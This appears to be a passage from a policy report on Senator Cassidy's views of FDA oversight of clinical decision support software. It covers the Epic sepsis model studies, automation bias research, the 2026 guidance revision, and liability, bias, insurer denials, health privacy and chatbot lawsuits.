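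Cassidy gave two examples of what he saw as the FDA exceeding its authority, neither of them about decision support. One was the FDA's claim of authority over tests that laboratories develop for their own use, which a federal court in Texas rejected in March 2025. The other was the market exclusivity the FDA grants to drugs for rare diseases. Cassidy agreed with that policy and had sponsored a bill to enact it, but he objected that the FDA was acting as if Congress had already passed the bill. His concern about agencies exceeding their authority was evidently more than a way to oppose policies he disliked.

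*Loper Bright* still matters for decision support because, if an FDA action against a developer went to court, the judge would interpret the four criteria without deferring to the agency. The ruling may change less than Cassidy hoped, since courts already usually gave informal guidance less deference than formal rules. A judge could also conclude that the FDA's reading is the best one, most likely on urgent decisions.

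### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known failure of decision support involves a sepsis model made by Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model when University of Michigan researchers tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021). They looked back at 38,455 hospitalizations at the university's health system between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the model's risk scores, calculated every 15 minutes, with records of who developed sepsis.

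The study's counts give these results for an alert at a score of 6 or higher:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18 percent of hospitalizations, and only 12 percent of those alerts were correct. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning it had a 63 percent chance of giving a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. A coin toss would have a 50 percent chance.

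In the 2023 white paper, Cassidy wrote that the model accurately predicted sepsis only "seven percent of the time". The study contains two 7 percent figures, but neither measures how often the model was right. One is the share of hospitalizations in which patients developed sepsis. The other is the share of sepsis patients (183 of 2,552) whom the model flagged and clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time, which measures what the model might have added to ordinary care. The model was right in about 80 percent of hospitalizations, but software that never raised an alert would have been right in 93 percent.

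The mistake may have come from relying on a commentary, Habib, Lin and Grant's *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (2021), which the white paper cites instead of the study itself. The white paper also says that the FDA "proposed" its 2022 guidance in response to the case. The guidance was final, as Cassidy recognized in his 2024 letter, and the FDA had published a draft of it almost two years before the study came out.

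Epic and the researchers disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. He also called for more regulatory oversight of clinical software, according to Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021).

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The area under the curve rose to between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system. At a threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. In the cases it caught, the model was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of clinicians, which supports Cassidy's view that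 delaying such tools can also harm patients. But more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### A warning in 2023, no safety concerns in 2024

In the white paper, Cassidy used the Epic case to warn against clinicians relying too heavily on algorithms. Seven months later, without mentioning Epic, he told the FDA that it had "failed to raise specific safety concerns" about decision support.

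Both statements could be true. Cassidy's letter criticized the FDA's argument, and one bad product does not show that a whole category is dangerous. The Michigan study did not show overreliance either, because it measured the model's predictions, not what clinicians did with them. About seven of every eight alerts were false, so staff may have been more likely to ignore the software than to trust it.

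This defense is only partial, because Cassidy also wrote that the guidance "unnecessarily calls into question the safety of these tools". He already knew of one tool, used at hundreds of hospitals, whose safety deserved to be questioned. On his own reading of the law, the FDA should have used the reclaiming power to deal with it. The secretary could have proposed an order covering sepsis alerts, cited the Michigan study and taken comments for 30 days. Cassidy did not suggest this in his letter, or otherwise advise the FDA on what to do about a tool like Epic's.

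### Do clinicians trust software too much?

More evidence on automation bias has appeared since Cassidy asked for it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's help, which raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When the model gave wrong advice, they resisted it 92 percent of the time if none of its cited sources seemed to support it, but only 35 percent if one did. The physicians judged which sources were supportive, so the wrong answers in the second group may have been more convincing. Even so, the result fits poorly with the fourth criterion, because Congress expected clinicians to rely less on a recommendation when they could see its basis.

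*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue samples, partly supports the FDA's claim about urgency. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 percent, the experts abandoned a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice from AI. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

The randomized trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found much less harm. Adopting a wrong AI answer made readers less accurate in only 12 of 5,264 observations, mainly because the AI was wrong just 120 times. Its errors misled readers about one time in ten. The danger of automation bias therefore depends heavily on how often the software is wrong, and a clinician can't learn that from the explanation of a single recommendation. The FDA recommends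 that makers of exempt software describe their validation studies, which would help, but it does not check those studies before the software goes on sale.

### The January 2026 revision

The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a corrected version on January 29. The main change is that the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA did not define "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) pointed out, but it gave examples. Software may now predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking history and a blood test, but the FDA will still regulate software that predicts that risk for the next 24 hours.

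The agency also loosened its reading of the second criterion. It no longer excludes information from the exemption merely because clinicians do not commonly discuss it with each other or with patients.

In practice, these changes give developers much of what they wanted, but the FDA did not concede Cassidy's legal argument. Software that gives a single recommendation still counts as a device, as Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* explains, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules against it. A later commissioner could reverse that choice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) likewise concluded that the agency had softened its position but kept its overall approach.

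The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) called this unusual for revisions of this size. Cassidy had objected to the 2022 guidance partly on those grounds, but in the 2026 FDA report, released six weeks after the changes, he did not object to the procedure. He repeated that the 2022 guidance conflicted with the statute and wrote that FDA review of these tools would probably slow advances in digital health. He mentioned the revision only in passing and did not say whether it stayed within the limits Congress had set.

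The revision makes no difference to a tool like Epic's:

| Criterion | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Probably meets it | Probably meets it |
| 2. Medical information | Meets it | Meets it |
| 3. Recommendations | Fails: a risk score for one disease, used for an urgent decision | Fails: a specific diagnostic result or alarm |
| 4. Independent review | Fails: too little time | Fails: too little time |

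The answer in the first row depends on which data the model uses. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the inputs to Epic's second version include laboratory values, vital signs and nursing assessments. The FDA does not generally count occasional vital signs as a pattern, but it does count hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, so a model that depended on those would fail the first criterion too. The new policy on single recommendations does not cover the tool, because it applies only to software that meets the other three criteria. The FDA also lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device.

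A developer could try to qualify by replacing the alarm with a daily report that a doctor would have time to review, listing possible explanations for a patient's worsening test results and the data behind each one. But each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality, according to the same study of Epic's second version. The redesigned software could therefore avoid FDA review, but it would lose the speed that made the alarm useful.

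## Liability, bias and harm to patients

When a hospital relies on software that the FDA never reviewed, a court hearing a patient's lawsuit may be the first authority to examine how it works. Cassidy has been asking since 2023 who should be liable in such cases but has not proposed an answer.

In the 2023 white paper, Cassidy wrote that a predictable framework would help people adopt AI tools, and that this required deciding whether liability lies with "the original developer, most recent developer, clinician, or other party". He thought the risks were greater for devices that keep learning, because later results may differ from earlier ones. At a HELP Committee hearing in March 2026, he asked Thomas Keane, the senior health technology official at HHS, "Who's liable?" about AI that works with patients' uploaded records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers raise questions about security of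 health data shared with AI tools* (2026). Keane replied that HHS had asked in December for public input on deploying AI safely and had received hundreds of responses.

### Who pays under current law

State law decides most of these cases. In a malpractice suit, the patient must show that a clinician gave worse care than a reasonably competent professional would, and that this caused the injury. Following a computer's advice is not a complete defense. A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own carelessness in choosing or maintaining equipment.

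In a product liability suit, which targets the maker, the patient must generally prove that a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). Many courts have refused to treat software as a product, because they saw it as a service or the expression of ideas. Some courts have recently allowed product liability claims over software when a company designs it, sells it widely and controls the feature that caused the harm.

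Federal law can block a suit that state law would allow. The 1976 device law stops states from adding their own safety requirements to the FDA's. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a suit proceed over a device with 510(k) clearance, which the FDA had mainly checked for equivalence to an older device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that the 1976 law blocked a suit over a device with premarket approval, because the FDA had examined that device's safety in detail.

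| How the product reached the market | Can an injured patient sue the maker under state law? |
|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Usually not, unless the maker broke an FDA requirement and state law imposes the same duty |
| 510(k) clearance | Usually yes |
| De Novo | Less settled; it may depend on the controls the FDA set for that type of device |
| No FDA review, because the product is exempt or is not a device | Device law does not prevent it |

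Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, so their makers can generally be sued. Cassidy's proposals could change that, though he has not discussed it. If Congress created a pathway for software that required a close safety review, makers could argue that they deserved the same protection from lawsuits as makers of approved devices, and Congress would have to decide whether to grant it. The FDA does not review exempt decision support software before sale, so lawsuits are a more important check on it.

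### A missed cancer

Suppose a vendor sells software that scores spots on lung scans from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of cancer and alerts the radiologist at 30 or above. A hospital's radiologists complain about false alarms, so the hospital raises the threshold to 50. A spot on a patient's scan then scores 40. The software gives no alert, the radiologist overlooks the spot, and the cancer spreads before anyone finds it.

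The patient could sue the radiologist for missing something a competent colleague would have seen. The patient could also sue the hospital for changing the threshold without checking how many cancers the new setting would miss. That claim looks strong, because the vendor's setting would have produced an alert.

The vendor would argue that the hospital had altered its product. The patient could reply that the vendor built in the adjustable threshold and should have warned customers about the danger of raising it. If the spot had scored 20, the hospital's change would have made no difference, and the claim against the vendor would depend on whether a better design would have recognized the cancer. If the product had premarket approval, the vendor would probably escape either claim, leaving the patient to seek damages from the hospital and the radiologist.

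Cassidy's list of candidates doesn't resolve this case, because the hospital provides the care and arguably also became the "most recent developer" when it changed the threshold.

### Should developers be responsible?

Doctors and hospitals want developers to take more of the responsibility. In the October 2026 campaign that Vaidya reported, provider groups argued that the makers of generative AI devices are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association had already asked for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors, saying that concern about liability makes doctors hesitate to use the technology. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association asked Sara Brenner, then the FDA's principal deputy commissioner, for standards under which vendors and developers would evaluate their devices after hospitals start using them,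 according to the association's summary. The association named bias, invented output and declining performance as problems that existing rules do not fully cover.

The providers' argument is strong when the fault lies in the model. A developer knows what data it used and can run thousands of tests, while a small hospital may have no one who can check the data or run the tests. The argument is weaker when a hospital changes a setting or uses the software on patients the developer did not design it for. Limiting doctors' liability can also weaken oversight, because a doctor who bears no risk from a computer's mistakes has less reason to look for them. A fair limit would cover errors that a careful doctor could not have noticed.

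The FDA can't give providers everything they want, because it decides what a maker must prove before sale but not who pays damages. It already requires device companies to provide that proof. Under the August 2026 discussion paper, they would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves, even if the supplier of the underlying model gave the FDA a confidential file (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

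Industry groups have replied mostly about regulation, not damages. The CTA, a trade group for consumer technology companies, told the FDA that few established protocols covered who should monitor generative AI tools once they are in use. It asked for partnerships between the agency, developers and health care organizations, and warned against burdensome mandates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include both developers and health systems, wants the FDA to consider, when it assesses risk, whether a qualified person reviews an output before it affects care. That is reasonable, but it could work against doctors in court. If a device faces lighter requirements because a doctor checks its output, the maker can argue that the doctor should have caught the error.

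Current law can already hold each party responsible for what it controlled: the vendor for its model and warnings, the hospital for its changes, and the doctor for mistakes that a competent doctor would catch. This supports Cassidy's preference for existing frameworks. The patient's main difficulty is proving what happened. In the lung scan case, the patient would need to find out that the hospital had changed the threshold, when it did so, and what score the software gave. Congress could help by requiring hospitals and vendors to keep those records, without making one party bear all the liability.

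### Bias

A model learns from the patients in its training data, and what it learns may not hold for others. Suppose a company trains software to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer, using photographs of mostly light skin. The software finds 90 percent of melanomas on light skin but only 60 percent on dark skin. If 95 percent of the melanomas in the company's test are on light skin, the overall detection rate is 88.5 percent, which hides the gap. In a clinic where half the melanomas are on dark skin, the rate is 75 percent.

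Better representation doesn't fix every kind of bias. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used program that selected patients for extra care. The program used each patient's predicted cost to estimate how sick they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

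Cassidy described the first kind of bias accurately in the 2023 white paper, and wrote that Congress might need to consider how to keep AI products from giving undue weight to potential biases. He also asked what the federal role should be, "if any", in addressing "social and/or political bias". That question combined very different problems. A company can count the melanomas its software misses in each group of patients, but no comparable test exists for political slant in a chatbot's answer about health policy.

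In the 2026 FDA report, Cassidy shifted his emphasis from action by Congress to the limits of what manufacturers can do. He wrote that "no algorithm can entirely remove bias", though understanding it was critically important, and that manufacturers had to balance concerns about bias against the quality of their data. Some remedies do involve this tradeoff. If the melanoma company discarded most of its photographs of light skin to make the groups equal, its software would probably get worse for light-skinned patients. Collecting more photographs of dark skin would improve both fairness and quality. In Obermeyer's case, too, reducing bias made the program better at its job of finding the sickest patients. Cassidy did not say which remedies he had in mind.

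The National Health Law Program, which advocates for low-income people, wants stronger civil rights protection. Patients can do little to protect themselves from this kind of harm, because someone whom the software passed over for extra care would probably not know that it had assigned a score, let alone how it scored patients of another race. But section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act already bars discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A hospital that faced new penalties for hidden flaws in a vendor's software might stop using it, even if it helped most patients, including those the law was meant to protect.

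HHS applied section 1557 to software in a 2024 rule. From May 2025, the rule required providers and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The program that Obermeyer studied did not use race as an input, so such a search could have missed it, although the general ban on discrimination would still have applied. The rule also puts these duties on providers and insurers, who often know less about the tools than the developers do.

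Enforcement is also weak. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases about policies that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Most biased algorithms would fall into that category. The case for better enforcement and for testing by developers is therefore stronger than the case for another ban.

### How much to explain

Cassidy wanted developers to be open about how they design AI tools so that doctors and patients would know when to use them. In the 2023 white paper, he called poor understanding of algorithms a barrier to adoption and cited a Pew survey in which 60 percent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable with a provider relying on AI in their care. He wrote that greater transparency would build trust, but this is true only of good products. An honest account of the melanoma software, for example, should make a doctor trust it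 less for patients with dark skin.

Cassidy's 2026 FDA report still called "explainability" important for the autonomy of patients and providers, but added a warning to manufacturers not to overload them with more information than is useful. This is sensible advice about what appears on a doctor's screen. A radiologist with dozens of scans to read needs to know how often the software misses cancers and in which patients it performs badly, not the details of its training. But the risk of overloading doctors would be a poor reason to withhold those details from the hospital's purchasing committee or from the FDA, whose staff have time to study them. Explanations can also mislead. Physicians accepted more of a language model's wrong answers when its sources seemed to support them.

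In December 2025, Keane's office at HHS proposed dropping a requirement that certified health record software give users information on how its predictive tools were developed and tested.

### Insurers that deny care

AI can also harm patients without giving medical advice. In the 2023 white paper, Cassidy welcomed software that lets insurers approve claims instantly, and cited an estimate that wider use of AI could cut national health spending by 5 to 10 percent. He also wrote that Congress must ensure AI tools do not deny patients access to care. Automated denials should be handled differently from automated approvals, because a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

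His examples came from two news investigations in 2023. ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected claims in batches, without reading them, after an algorithm flagged them. Cigna said that the system was simple sorting technology, and that it reviewed claims only after patients had been treated. STAT investigated naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company whose algorithm predicted how long patients in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, would need care after leaving the hospital. UnitedHealth said that the tool guided caregivers and did not make coverage decisions.

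Patients sued Cigna over its system, and UnitedHealth and Humana over their use of naviHealth's algorithm. The cases were still pending in August 2026, but under the rulings so far, the claims patients can pursue depend heavily on their type of insurance. The Congressional Research Service, which describes the suits without naming the insurers, reports that federal law did not block state consumer protection claims over the batch denials in a private health plan. In the two Medicare Advantage cases, the judges held that Medicare law blocked such claims but not others, such as breach of contract.

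An April 2023 federal rule, issued before Cassidy's paper, requires Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient and to have a qualified health professional review a denial before issuing it. The rule addresses the concern about naviHealth more directly than anything Cassidy proposed. But the Cigna case, which involved private insurance, suggests how an insurer could satisfy such a rule only on paper, since a doctor signed those denials. To know whether the reviews were real, regulators would need to see how long doctors spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the software.

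### Health data outside HIPAA

HIPAA's privacy rule covers health plans, most health care providers, claims clearinghouses and the companies that handle data for them. It generally does not cover a fitness app or a chatbot to which someone uploads a medical record. In 2023 Cassidy asked whether Congress should change this. He also noted that AI can help make records anonymous but can also help identify people in supposedly anonymous records.

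At the March 2026 hearing, for example, he said that if a person uploads genetic data to an AI tool, insurers might somehow get around the law and use the data against that person's relatives. He was presumably referring to a 2008 law that bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or decide eligibility but does not cover life or disability insurance. He suggested "a box that pops up" to warn users that the company could use their data for marketing unless they refused, Nextgov reported.

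A warning of this kind would help users who read it, but not the relatives in his example, who never see the box and cannot refuse. When asked whether HHS could address the privacy risks with its current powers, Keane said he did not think it could regulate data that patients had agreed to release.

Existing state laws protect some users of health apps and devices, but people in states without such laws have less protection. Users have sued the makers of the Flo period tracker and the Whoop fitness band under a California medical privacy law, according to the Congressional Research Service. An Illinois law on biometric data has been the basis for claims over an app that scans faces to assess skin.

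Cassidy has only raised questions about liability, but he has introduced bills on privacy. In November 2025 he introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which would direct HHS, in consultation with the Federal Trade Commission, to write privacy and security rules for health apps, wearable devices and similar products outside HIPAA. Earlier that year he and Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require consumer genetic testing companies to delete customers' data on request. Both bills follow his rule for regulating AI, because each addresses a specific gap in existing law and applies whether or not a company uses AI.

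The American Hospital Association supported that general approach in its reply to the white paper, a letter to Cassidy covered in Becker's Hospital Review's *AHA to Congress*. The association adopted his comparison with software and added that uniform rules for all industries might fail to address safety and privacy risks unique to health care.

### Chatbots and minors

In 2025, Cassidy and Senator Josh Hawley wrote to chatbot developers to ask for stronger safeguards for minors. Such a letter can embarrass a company or signal that legislation may follow, but it does not require the company to do anything.

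Families have sued chatbot companies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a judge allowed product liability claims to proceed over the design of a chatbot that plays fictional characters, including its alleged lack of age checks. The judge also let the plaintiff pursue Google as a component supplier, because its language model allegedly powered the chatbot. That reasoning could matter for medical devices built on another company's model. But no court had decided the merits of such claims by August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

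Several states now require companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts. The Trump administration wants a single, light national standard for AI and has created a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with its policy. It is unclear whether the task force is reviewing any state AI laws on health.

The judge in *Garcia* dismissed the parts of the product liability claim that concerned what the chatbot expressed. If other courts rule the same way, a family could sue over missing age checks, but a person with chest pain whom a chatbot wrongly reassured would have a much harder case, because the harm came from the chatbot's answer.
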